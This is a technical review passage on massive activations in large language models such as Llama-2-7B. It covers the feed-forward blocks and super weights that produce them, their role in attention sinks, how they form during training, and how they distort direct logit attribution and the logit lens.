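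Owen and colleagues later found massive activations at tokens outside the three classes, including ordinary words such as "polished", "mass" and "cold", in two Gemma 3 models and Falcon-7B. Delisle and Tan provide indirect evidence about newer models. When they left out the first position, the first principal component's share of the variance fell from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, as expected if almost all the massive activations were at that position. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share was still 99.7%, so other tokens must have them too.

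### Why they are not outlier features

Sun and colleagues tested whether massive activations occur in the same coordinates as outlier features in Llama-2-7B and 13B. They used the 2022 criterion of Dettmers and colleagues, counting a coordinate as an outlier feature if it met the thresholds in more than 90 of 100 texts. They found 10 outlier features in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model, none of them in coordinates where massive activations occur.

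Massive activations occur at too few tokens to meet the criterion by themselves, so the comparison tests whether the spike dimensions are also large at ordinary tokens. In these two models, the spike dimensions are not large at ordinary tokens by this criterion.

This result may not hold for GPT-2. Kaul and colleagues plotted the residual stream of GPT-2 Medium and found that the same coordinates were large at every token and most extreme at the first. They describe the pattern as common to many models, including Llama. This does not necessarily contradict the Llama-2 counts, because the threshold of 6 is absolute. A coordinate with a value of 3 at every token of Llama-2-7B would be fifteen times the median but still fall below the threshold.

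### Setting the values to zero or to their mean

Sun and colleagues then tested whether the models depend on these values. They changed the hidden state once, at the layer where massive activations first appear, and ran the rest of the computation as usual. One version set the massive activations to zero, and the other set each to its average over 100 texts. The table shows perplexity on WikiText and average accuracy on five multiple-choice and yes/no tests.

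| Change | Llama-2-7B perplexity | Llama-2-7B accuracy | Llama-2-13B perplexity | Llama-2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Random guessing would score about 40% on these tests, so zeroing a few values destroyed all useful ability in both models. Zeroing the same number of values of about median size did no harm. The infinite perplexity may be a numerical overflow, since Owen and colleagues measured 8,115 when they repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7B, but the model is useless at either perplexity.

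The result for the mean is more surprising because it implies that the exact values contain almost no text-specific information that the model uses.

### Constant biases

In a linear layer $y=Wx+b$, the bias $b$ is the same for every input. Sun and colleagues argue that massive activations serve as biases of this kind, which the model stores in the residual streams of a few tokens.

Their first piece of evidence is that the values vary little. Over 100 texts, the two largest in Llama-2-7B averaged 2,557 and −1,507, with standard deviations of 141 and 83. In Llama-2-13B, the standard deviations were about 1% of the averages. By contrast, a value near the top 1% in Llama-2-7B averaged −0.14 with a standard deviation of 0.6.

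A standard deviation of 141 is still about 700 times the median magnitude, so one might expect removing that variation to have some effect. Normalization explains why it has so little. For a spike token in Llama-2-7B with average values, the two massive activations determine almost the whole divisor:

$$\rho\approx\sqrt{\frac{2557^2+1507^2}{4096}}\approx 46.$$

If we ignore the learned scales, the next block receives about 55 and −32 in the spike dimensions, and about 0.004 for a coordinate of median size. If both massive activations grow by 5%, so does the divisor, and the block still receives 55 and −32. The two activations seem to vary together, since the standard deviation of each is 5.5% of its mean. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also found that the ratios between a model's massive activations are nearly fixed.

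The same calculation makes the zeroing experiment harder to interpret. Without massive activations, the divisor at a spike token would fall from 46 to perhaps 0.4, judging by the size of ordinary values. Every other coordinate of that token would then reach the next block about a hundred times larger than usual, so zeroing two numbers changes everything that later layers receive from the token. The collapse shows that the model relies on the normalized values of its spike tokens, but it does not isolate what the two numbers do on their own.

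The second piece of evidence concerns what spike tokens send to other tokens. From layer 3 of Llama-2-7B onwards, the spike tokens are attention sinks, the full stop as well as the first token. Attention scores between ordinary tokens are mostly negative, whereas an ordinary token's score for a spike token is slightly positive, and the softmax turns this gap into a large share of the weight. Sun and colleagues split the output of attention at token $k$ into two sums:

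$$\sum_{i\le k}p_i^k v_i=\sum_{i\in C}p_i^k v_i+\sum_{i\notin C}p_i^k v_i.$$

Here $p_i^k$ is the weight that token $k$ gives to token $i$, $v_i$ is the value vector of token $i$, and $C$ is the set of spike tokens. For "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", $C$ contains "Summer" and the first full stop. The sum over $C$ was nearly identical for all receiving tokens. Four other prompts gave very similar sums within each of the three layers plotted. Attention was therefore acting like a bias, adding roughly the same vector to every token whatever the text.

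Normalization partly explains this too. It turns all spike tokens into nearly the same vector, so their value vectors are nearly constant. But the weights $p_i^k$ can still differ, and a head that attends to a relevant token elsewhere will add less of the constant vector. The evidence comes from plots for a handful of short prompts in one model, which support an approximate bias but not an exact one.

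Sun and colleagues explain models' use of the first token the same way Xiao and colleagues explained attention sinks. They add that a full stop carries little meaning, so little is lost when the model overwrites it, though this does not explain words such as "polished".

### The 2025 re-examination

Sun and colleagues had tried zeroing massive activations in only two language models, both from the Llama 2 family. Owen and colleagues examined 18 models, with and without the BOS token. They also computed separate averages for the first token and for later tokens, whose massive activations can differ greatly in size. The table shows WikiText perplexities for ten of the models with the BOS token included. OLMo-7B is an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

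| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 | 7.14 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 |

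Setting massive activations to their means was harmless in all of these models, so the finding that they are nearly constant holds well beyond Llama 2. Zeroing them made almost no difference in GPT-2, OPT-6.7B and Phi-4, so the finding that models depend on them does not generalize as widely. OLMo-2-7B, the successor to OLMo-7B, had no massive activations.

Owen and colleagues found no property that reliably separates the two groups. Most of the unharmed models have feed-forward blocks without Llama's multiplication of two projections, but Phi-4 has it and was unharmed, while Falcon-7B lacks it and was harmed. Size does not explain the difference. Among the Gemma 3 models, zeroing raised the perplexity of the 4-billion-parameter version from 6.88 to 172 but hardly affected the 12-billion-parameter version. Models whose values rise suddenly, stay level and fall suddenly tended to be harmed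 most, though Gemma-7B was severely harmed without following that pattern.

Part of the variation may come from the test itself, which zeroes the values only once. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that some models, including Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, develop massive activations in more than one stage. In such a model, a later block could restore the zeroed values, so a small drop in performance would not show that the model works without them. Falcon-2-11B, whose perplexity rose only from 4.91 to 5.28, may be an example because its largest values increase in several steps.

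The damage also varied between models in other experiments. Oh and colleagues zeroed the five rows of weights most responsible for the massive activations in each model. Perplexity on WikiText rose from 5.75 to 105 in Llama-3-8B and from 1.41 to 1,786 in Llama-3.1-405B. The damage was also severe in Mistral-7B, while in Microsoft's Phi-3 family it depended on model size. When Raman and colleagues removed the massive values from the output of the feed-forward block that produces them, perplexity rose from 6.9 to about 21,600 in Llama-3.1-8B but only from 14.80 to 14.91 in a larger version of GPT-2.

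When Raman and colleagues zeroed the large value one step earlier, inside the feed-forward block, massive activations never formed, yet Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity rose only to 7.15. If the model needs massive activations, this should have been about as harmful as removing them at the block's output. The result also conflicts with that of Oh and colleagues, whose change to the weights acts at almost the same point. Oh and colleagues zeroed five entries at every token, while Raman and colleagues replaced only the massive values, but it is not obvious why that would matter so much. For now, the collapse of Llama models without massive activations has much more support, since all four groups measured it in some form.

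Given the 2025 results, an analyst cannot tell from a value's size whether a model depends on it. This has to be tested for each model, preferably by replacing the value with its mean as well as with zero. The original conclusion still holds for the Llama and Mistral models in these tests, and zeroing the whole residual stream of a spike token in a middle layer risks breaking them, though it would have seemed harmless in GPT-2.

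## 2024 to 2026: how a massive activation is written, carried and erased

In Llama-2-7B, one feed-forward block near the start of the network writes the massive activations, and another near the end cancels them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found this by comparing the largest values in the residual stream with what each block adds to it. They call blocks that write massive activations step-up blocks and blocks that cancel them step-down blocks.

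The table shows where these blocks are in seven models. Odd-numbered blocks are attention blocks and even-numbered blocks are feed-forward blocks, so block 4 is the feed-forward block of layer 2. The step-up entry for Llama-3-8B follows from the work of Oh and colleagues, who traced that model's massive activations to layer 2.

| Model | Number of blocks | Step-up | Step-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
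| Llama-2-13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 |
| Llama-3-8B | 64 | 4 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

All the step-up blocks are feed-forward blocks. Attention blocks help cancel the massive activations in four of the models, and in Qwen3-14B an attention block does so alone. In Llama-3-8B the step-down block is the last block, so the massive activations stay in the residual stream until the final addition.

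Between the two ends, the running sum carries the values forward. The middle blocks typically add 100 to 1,000 times less in the spike dimensions, so the values look constant for most of the network's depth.

Accounts differ slightly on how the massive activation disappears. Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe an abrupt fall, while *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a gradual cancellation over the last layers of Llama-2-7B. The 2025 paper also reports unusually large weights in the feed-forward blocks of layer 2 and the last two layers.

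Normalization may be one reason some models need several step-down blocks. A step-down block receives a normalized copy of the stream, which is almost the same whether the massive activation is 2,400 or 2,700. The block therefore cannot match its output to the activation's exact size, and a later block has to remove the remainder.

### A feed-forward block that squares its input

Llama's type of feed-forward block, known as SwiGLU, can produce such large values because it multiplies two projections of the same input. Let $h$ be the normalized input for one token, with the learned scales folded into the weight matrices. The block computes

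$$F(h)=W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot W_{\text{up}}h\big),\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(a)=\frac{a}{1+e^{-a}}.$$

SiLU returns almost $a$ when $a$ is large and positive, and almost zero when $a$ is large and negative. In Llama-2-7B, the vector inside the brackets has 11,008 coordinates, called neurons. Neuron $i$ has a row $g_i$ in $W_{\text{gate}}$ and a row $u_i$ in $W_{\text{up}}$, and it writes to coordinate $k$ of the stream with weight $D_{ki}$, an entry of $W_{\text{down}}$.

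Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that SiLU changes little at the spike tokens of Llama-2-7B's step-up block, so they replaced $\mathrm{SiLU}(a)$ with $a$. Coordinate $k$ of the output is then

$$F_k(h)\approx\sum_i D_{ki}\,(g_i^\top h)(u_i^\top h)=h^\top U_k h,\qquad U_k=\sum_i D_{ki}\,g_i u_i^\top.$$

This is a quadratic form, meaning that every term contains the input twice. Only the symmetric part of the matrix, $S_k=\tfrac12(U_k+U_k^\top)$, affects the result. A symmetric matrix splits into perpendicular directions (eigenvectors), each with its own gain (eigenvalue). For the spike dimensions, one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is far larger than all the others. If $s$ is its eigenvector, with length 1, and $\theta$ is the angle between $s$ and $h$, then

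$$F_k(h)\approx\lambda_k\,(s^\top h)^2=\lambda_k\,d\cos^2\theta.$$

The last step holds because RMSNorm gives $h$ a length of $\sqrt d$. The paper ends the derivation with $\lambda_k\sqrt d\cos\theta$, which is a slip, because squaring $\sqrt d\cos\theta$ gives $d\cos^2\theta$.

In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between $s$ and a random vector is typically about 1/64, which makes $d\cos^2\theta$ about 1. For a token with a cosine of 0.5, it is 1,024. Without squaring, $\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$ would give only 1 and 32, which would not explain how a token only moderately aligned with $s$ gets values a thousand times larger than the rest.

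The formula accounts for most of the regularities that researchers had observed:

- Massive activations occur in few coordinates because few of the matrices $U_k$ are large. In Llama-3-8B the large ones belong to coordinates 788, 1384 and 4062, and they occur only in the step-up and step-down blocks.
- They appear together and in nearly fixed ratios because the spike dimensions share almost the same eigenvector $s$. The ratio between two of them is the ratio of their eigenvalues, whatever the token.
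- They occur at few tokens because most tokens have almost no component along $s$.

A single neuron can produce this structure. If neuron $i$ has very large output weights, and its rows $g_i$ and $u_i$ are nearly parallel, then $U_k$ is close to $D_{ki}\,g_i u_i^\top$ for every coordinate $k$ that the neuron writes to strongly. Each of these matrices has one dominant eigenvector, which points along $g_i$. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found a few very large entries in $W_{\text{down}}$, and nearly parallel rows $g_i$ and $u_i$ for the same neurons.

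### One weight, a few neurons or one input coordinate

Other groups have traced massive activations to different parts of the same block. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, traced them to single entries of $W_{\text{down}}$, which they call super weights. In the first-generation Llama-7B, the super weight connects neuron 7003 of layer 3 to coordinate 3968 of the residual stream. Setting it to zero reduced the massive activation by 75%. The table shows the other effects, with accuracy averaged over seven tests.

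| Change to Llama-7B | WikiText perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.67 | 70.1% |
| Remove the super weight | 1,211 | 35.1% |
| Remove the 7,000 largest other weights | 6.08 | 69.2% |
| Remove the super weight, restore the massive activation | 721 | 50.1% |

The last row shows that the super weight does more than create the massive activation. Restoring the activation recovered a little over 40% of the lost accuracy, and perplexity remained very high. One likely reason is that the weight also writes to coordinate 3968 at all the other tokens. Even the 40% figure may be too high. Two of the seven restored scores match the original model's to the second decimal, which looks like a copying error.

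Without its super weight, Llama-7B tends to predict common function words and punctuation. For "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's top prediction is "the", at 9.0%. Across 500 other prompts, removing the weight roughly doubled the probability of "the" and made a comma about ten times as likely.

Oh and colleagues ranked the neurons in one early layer by their values at the BOS token and gave the name massive weights to the top-ranked neurons' rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$. Zeroing the rows of the top five neurons ruined Llama-3-8B. When they kept those five and zeroed the rows of all the other neurons in that layer, perplexity rose only from 5.75 to 10.15, and average accuracy fell from 73.0% to 71.0%. Writing the massive activations therefore seems to be most of what this feed-forward block contributes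 on these tests. Keeping five neurons was not enough in Llama-3-70B, where accuracy fell from 80.1% to 59.4%. The larger models needed about thirty.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, looked one step earlier, at the input of the step-up block. In one example, they gave Llama-3.2-1B five random tokens, and coordinate 894 of the normalized input was 8.8 at the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 at the others. They call this coordinate the massive activation gating channel. They then fed the block random vectors with the largest value placed at different coordinates. The output contained massive activations when that value was at coordinate 894, but not at 0 or 1742.

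They also derived what the block computes when one input coordinate is very large. If coordinate $c$ has the value $x$ and $x$ grows, the output approaches

$$F(h)\approx x^2\sum_{i:\,g_{ic}>0} g_{ic}\,u_{ic}\,D_i,$$

where $g_{ic}$ and $u_{ic}$ are the entries of $g_i$ and $u_i$ that read coordinate $c$, and $D_i$ is the column of $W_{\text{down}}$ through which neuron $i$ writes. The condition $g_{ic}>0$ comes from SiLU, which switches off neurons with a strongly negative gate value. In Llama-3.2-1B, neuron 1417 dominates the sum almost completely, so the output is nearly a multiple of a single column. That column has its large entries in the spike dimensions.

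The three accounts describe the same path. The table shows the neurons they identified, with layers counted from 1.

| Model | Layer | Super weight in Yu and colleagues | Top neurons in Oh and colleagues | Gating channel and neurons in Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2 | neuron 7890 to coordinate 2533 | 7890, 10411 | 310; 10411, 7890 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 | neuron 7678 to coordinate 4743 | 7678, 8811 | not studied |
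| Mistral-7B | 2 | neuron 7310 to coordinate 2070 | 7310, 8572 | not studied |
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | not listed | 2427, 198 | 717; 2427, 198 |

Mao and colleagues' results in the last row are for a DeepSeek model built on Llama-3.1-8B. The coordinates in the third column are all spike dimensions that Sun and colleagues (2024) had found from activations alone. This close agreement between groups using different methods makes the overall path very credible for these models.

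Yu and colleagues state that super weights always occur in an early layer, but their own list includes one in layer 25 of 32 in OLMo-7B. That model has four super weights, all writing to coordinate 269.

Mixture-of-experts models, which have several feed-forward blocks called experts in each layer, concentrate the writing of massive activations further. Oh and colleagues found that Mixtral sends the BOS token almost entirely to one of eight experts in the layer where its massive activations arise. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that removing three of the 6,144 experts in Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B makes the model produce repetitive, uninformative text.

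### Where the accounts disagree

Mao and colleagues dispute the step in which Sun, Canziani and colleagues replace SiLU with the identity. Mao's group compared the gate vector before and after SiLU at the first token of six models. If SiLU acted as the identity, the cosine similarity and the ratio of lengths would both be 1. They were 0.97 and 0.81 in Llama-2-7B, 0.86 and 0.62 in Llama-3.2-1B, and 0.23 and 0.16 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

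The approximation is therefore poor for the whole vector in most of these models. However, the quadratic explanation only requires SiLU to leave the gate values of the few dominant neurons roughly unchanged, which happens when those values are large and positive. Mao and colleagues' own formula is also quadratic in $x$ and differs mainly in leaving out the neurons that SiLU switches off, so the objection corrects the derivation but the conclusion still holds.

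Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, emphasize the normalization before the step-up block. In Qwen3-4B, the massive activations appear in layer 7. That layer's learned normalization scales enlarge the first token's vector much more than other tokens' vectors, because more of its magnitude is in coordinates with large scales. When Shi and colleagues removed this normalization, the massive activations still formed but were much smaller. This fits well with a gating channel, since a large learned scale at that coordinate would increase its value before the block squares it.

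Their other ablation is harder to reconcile with a single source. When they removed the feed-forward block of layer 7, large values still appeared at the first token in the middle layers but faded in later ones, so other blocks can apparently produce a weaker version. Shi and colleagues also place the start in layer 6 for Llama-3.1-8B, while the DeepSeek model built on it has its step-up block in layer 2. In Llama-3.1, the first token's vector keeps growing after first becoming large, so the layer identified as the start may depend on the measure used.

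### Why the first token and the full stop

The step-up block produces massive activations only if a token's vector points roughly along $s$. Almost any token's vector does so at the first position. In the seven models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested, between 98.40% and 99.93% of the vocabulary became spike tokens there, but the same tokens rarely became spike tokens later in a text.

Their explanation starts from the fact that the first token can attend only to itself. A softmax over a single score is always 1, so every head passes on the token's own value vector in full, whatever the query and key are. For the first token, the attention block is therefore a fixed linear map,

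$$F_{\text{attn}}(h)=\Big(\sum_i W_O^{(i)}W_V^{(i)}\Big)h,$$

where $W_V^{(i)}$ computes the value vector of head $i$ and $W_O^{(i)}$ projects it back to the stream. In the early layers, this map moves the first token's vector towards $s$. At later positions the heads mix in other tokens, and the result changes with the text.

To move 32,000 different embeddings in the same direction, a fixed map would have to amplify something that nearly all of them have in common. The rare characters that do not become spike tokens fit this idea, because their embeddings have stayed close to their random starting values and so may lack whatever the trained embeddings share.

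Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *What Makes Position Zero Special?* They traced the attention sink at the first position to a subnetwork of two blocks. They found that the sink depends on the structure of causal attention, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, rather than on the meaning of the first token.

Full stops and line breaks become isolated in a similar way. Their embeddings are large in the coordinates where the early normalizations have large learned scales, so their vectors are unusually long after normalization. In several early heads, this gives each of these tokens a high attention score with itself, so it attends mostly to itself even though other tokens are available. Those heads then apply nearly the same fixed map to it as to the first token, which brings it close to $s$.

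Position matters less for some special tokens. Oh and colleagues found that the BOS token has massive activations in Llama-3-8B wherever they insert it. In Llama-2-7B, it has them at the start of their example sentence but not in the middle or at the end. The first word does not always become a spike token, and in Mistral-7B the first full stop can become one when the first word does not.

### From massive activation to attention sink

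Normalization turns every spike token into nearly the same vector. In Llama-2-7B, that vector is about 55.1 and −32.5 in the two spike dimensions and close to zero elsewhere. If the other 4,094 coordinates have a root mean square of 0.4 before normalization, together they make up less than 0.01% of the vector's squared length, so two spike tokens could differ in all of them and still have a cosine similarity above 0.999.

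Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the vectors of different spike tokens in Llama-2-7B varied before the step-up block, but their cosine similarities were close to 1 after it.

A nearly constant input gives a nearly constant key. A head computes its key by multiplying the normalized vector by a matrix $W_K$, which has one row for each coordinate of the stream. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rows for the two spike dimensions, then

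$$k\approx 55.1\,r_1-32.5\,r_2.$$

The model's weights determine this vector, and it hardly changes with the text. An ordinary token's key instead combines thousands of rows in proportions that depend on the token and its context.

A fixed key becomes an attention sink when the queries of ordinary tokens match it better than they match each other's keys. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found this pattern in heads with attention sinks but not in other heads. A moderate gap in scores is enough. If the first token's score is 5 higher than that of each of 99 other tokens, it receives $e^5/(e^5+99)$, or 60%, of the attention. With a gap of 8, it receives 97%.

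Their equations leave out the rotation that Llama applies to queries and keys. The rotation angles depend on position, so the score between a query and even a fixed key can change with distance.

An and colleagues found that in layer 3 of Llama-2-7B, the queries and the spike tokens' keys line up in dimensions 58 and 122 of the heads, which makes their products large. The same tokens have unusually small value vectors, so a head can put most of its attention on a spike token and add little to the residual stream. The share of attention going to such tokens ranged from about 20% to 95% across heads, so this does not reduce the output of all heads equally.

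Mao and colleagues tested the causal link between massive activations and attention sinks in Llama-3.2-1B. They overwrote only the first token's gating channel at the input of the step-up block, then measured how much attention that token received in the next layer, averaged over heads and positions in ten sentences. The token received 89% of the attention in the unmodified model and about 46% when they set the channel to −7.5 or lower. They show the output for one strongly negative value, −25, and the massive activations had disappeared there.

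Part of the remaining 46% is unavoidable, because tokens near the start have few others to attend to. In a ten-token sentence, even attention would give the first token 29% on average. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the massive activation causes most of the sink in that layer.

The same experiment weakens the claim that one coordinate controls everything. With the gating channel at zero, or even at −2.5, the first token still received about 89% of the attention. The rest of the token's vector must also help activate the dominant neuron, and only a strongly negative value in the gating channel overcomes that contribution. A smaller massive activation may also be enough for a full sink, since it would still dominate the divisor at that token and give almost the same key. The sink's failure at strongly negative values also shows that SiLU matters in this model, because a purely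 quadratic block would produce a large output for large values of either sign.

Some evidence suggests that attention sinks on the first token can start without massive activations. In Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues saw a sink in the attention block of layer 7, which runs before the feed-forward block that writes the massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also trained models that form sinks with only small spikes, so massive activations are only one way to form a sink, though they are the way these pretrained models use.

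The spike dimensions are nevertheless important to the attention blocks of a trained model. When Shi and colleagues zeroed the largest coordinates of the first token's input to attention in Qwen3-4B, accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 86.7% to 29.1%. Zeroing randomly chosen coordinates lowered it to 57.5%.

*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) also supports the link to attention, with evidence from models that replace many of the usual softmax attention layers with linear ones, which need less compute. When only a few softmax layers remain, massive activations appear as isolated spikes just before those layers. As softmax layers become more frequent, the spikes merge into the long plateau seen in Llama.

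### When they appear during training

A newly initialized network has no massive activations. Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, tracked them across checkpoints of nine Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. For each layer, they divided the largest value by the median and averaged the ratio over ten texts.

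In the middle layers, the ratio of the largest activation to the median rose quickly at first, then more slowly, and was still rising when training ended after 143,000 steps. In the first few layers and the last one or two, it usually peaked within the first 60,000 steps and then declined. At the end of training, the largest activation was 83 times the median in the smallest model, about 2,350 times in the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 3,200 times in the largest. By the usual definition, the smallest model therefore has no massive activations, although its largest values follow a similar pattern.

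Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues fitted each layer's history with the curve

$$f(t)=A\,e^{-\lambda x_t}\log x_t+K,\qquad x_t=\gamma t+t_0,$$

where $t$ is the training step. It explained 98.4% of the variation on average over 188 layers. With five adjustable parameters and such smooth histories, a good fit is not very surprising, and the authors have no theory that predicts this form. The curve is best read as a description: $\lambda$ near zero gives the steady rise of the middle layers, and a larger $\lambda$ gives an early peak followed by decline.

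Pythia models use LayerNorm and ordinary feed-forward blocks without SwiGLU's product of two projections, so their massive activations may develop differently during training from Llama's. Sun, Canziani and colleagues provide a coarser comparison for a Llama-style model with seven billion parameters, which they trained on 100 billion tokens and on 200 billion. The largest activation was 3,818 with the shorter training and 1,848 with the longer one, while the share of heads with an attention sink rose from 46.0% to 63.3% and perplexity improved from 10.1 to 9.5. Longer training can thus make sinks more common while massive activations shrink, which makes sense if a value in the low thousands already fixes the normalized vector.

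The first two layers seem to lack attention sinks throughout training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) examined three models with about one billion parameters at ten checkpoints each, and found no head in those layers that focused on the first token at any checkpoint. Fine-tuning also leaves the source of the massive activations in place. Yu and colleagues found the super weights of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B at the same coordinates after instruction tuning, so an analyst can usually look up the base model's spike dimensions and expect the same ones in its chat version.

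## Moving direct logit attribution from GPT-2 to Llama

In GPT-2 small, direct logit attribution often points to a few attention heads. Wang and colleagues used it to find the heads that copy the right name. *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) later applied it to acronym prediction. GPT-2 small predicts the third letter of an acronym mostly through three heads, but it often fails when that letter is A or S. Attribution on the failed examples identified one of the three, head 10.10, as the main source of the error.

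Attention heads look less specialized in Llama than in GPT-2. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", where a model can recall "Apple" or copy "Google". In Llama-3.1-8B, they found one head that strongly supports the copied answer, while support for the recalled answer was spread over many heads. This may be unrelated to massive activations, since Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads and GPT-2 small has 144. Massive activations cause a different problem, which depends on the token at which the analyst reads the scores.

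### Two large scores that cancel

The formula for attribution is the same in both models apart from LayerNorm's mean and bias, but some of its terms are far larger in Llama. At a spike token, an early step-up block writes values in the hundreds or thousands, and a late step-down block writes nearly the opposite. Suppose they write $a$ and $-(a-r)$ in spike dimension $k$, where $r$ is a small remainder. Their scores are

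$$\frac{w_k\,a}{\rho}\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\frac{w_k\,(a-r)}{\rho}.$$

The divisor $\rho$ is computed from the final residual stream, where the two values have already cancelled, so attribution divides a huge number by one of ordinary size.

In an invented example, a model has 4,096 coordinates and one spike dimension, where $w_k$ is 0.01. The step-up block writes +2,000 to that dimension, the step-down block writes −1,990, and neither writes anything else. The final divisor is 2, and the right token leads the wrong one by 1 nat.

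The right-hand column of the table gives the direct effect as Baroni and colleagues define it. They subtract the component's output $c$ from the final stream $x$, normalize again and measure how much the result changes:

$$\mathrm{DE}(c)=\frac{w\cdot x}{\rho(x)}-\frac{w\cdot(x-c)}{\rho(x-c)}.$$

| Component (invented numbers) | Attribution score | Margin after removal | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
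| Step-up block | +10.00 | −0.58 | +1.58 |
| Step-down block | −9.95 | +0.70 | +0.30 |
| Both together | +0.05 | +0.95 | +0.05 |

Attribution would rank these two blocks first and last in the model, although together they contribute almost nothing. RMSNorm limits every coordinate to $\sqrt d$, here 64, so the spike dimension can add at most 0.64 nats to this margin, and a score of 10 nats cannot be a real contribution.

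The step-down block's score of −9.95 even has the wrong sign, since removing the block lowers the margin. Without the block, the value of 2,000 stays in the residual stream and raises the divisor from 2 to about 31, which shrinks every other component's contribution.

Adding the two scores before ranking solves the problem in this example. In some models, it takes more than one block to cancel a massive activation, and the sum then has to include all of those blocks' scores.

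Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured the opposite writes in Llama and Qwen models, but the scores above are derived, and their size in a real model depends on the unembedding weights in the spike dimensions. These weights may be small, since Cancedda (2024) found in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* that tokens that draw attention from many others had large components in the band of unembedding directions that affects the logits least. However, a weight of 0.001 in the example would still produce scores of about +1 and −1, each as large as the whole margin.

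### Erasure in a four-layer model

Attribution can mislead in the same way without massive activations. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, demonstrated this in GELU-4L, a GPT-2-style model with four layers and 512 coordinates. They tracked how much of one component's output $b$ remained in a later stream $a$ using the projection ratio,

$$\mathrm{PR}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|b\|^2},$$

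which is 1 if all of $b$ is still there and 0 if none of it is.

The output of head L0H2, in the first layer, stayed at a ratio of about 1 through the second layer. In the third layer, six of the eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of it. To test whether these heads were responding to L0H2, Janiak and colleagues removed L0H2's output from the input to the heads' value vectors. The ratio after the third layer's attention block was then 0.91 instead of 0.12, so most of the erasure depended on L0H2's output.

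The attribution scores of L0H2 and the erasing heads were negatively correlated (r = −0.70). On average, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution.

Janiak and colleagues then wrote four prompts on which direct logit attribution scores would mislead. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", where the model's log probability for "bottom" is 1.07 nats higher than for "top". Head L0H2 received a significant score for "bottom". They replaced the head's input with unrelated text 300 times, and the score hardly changed, so the head was not using the sentence about the cupboard. Replacing the input strongly changed the scores of the four other heads they tested.

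This test should also expose a step-up block at a spike token, since the block's output there barely depends on the text. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different right answers, which makes such constant scores cancel if they favour some answers and oppose others. They also recommend checking attribution with activation patching. Their evidence comes from one head in one small model, so it shows that the error can occur but not how common it is in Llama.

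### The logit lens at a spike token

The logit lens decodes each middle layer as if it were the last. It normalizes the residual stream at that layer and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives a provisional prediction.

At a spike token this prediction would be nearly the same for every text. After normalization, such a token in Llama-2-7B has about 55.1 and −32.5 in the two spike dimensions and almost nothing elsewhere. With the final scales folded into the unembedding vector $u_t$ of vocabulary token $t$, the lens gives

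$$\mathrm{logit}_t\approx 55.1\,u_{t,1415}-32.5\,u_{t,2533}.$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the text. The lens returns a fixed list of words if the unembedding weights in the spike dimensions are large, and a nearly flat distribution if they are close to zero. Neither output reveals much about the token's content.

The lens reading would also change abruptly when the step-down block removes the spike. An analyst could mistake that block for the layer where the prediction forms, although the main change is that the divisor has fallen from about 46 to an ordinary value. One remedy is to set the spike dimensions to zero in the copy passed to the lens, which doesn't affect the model's own computation.

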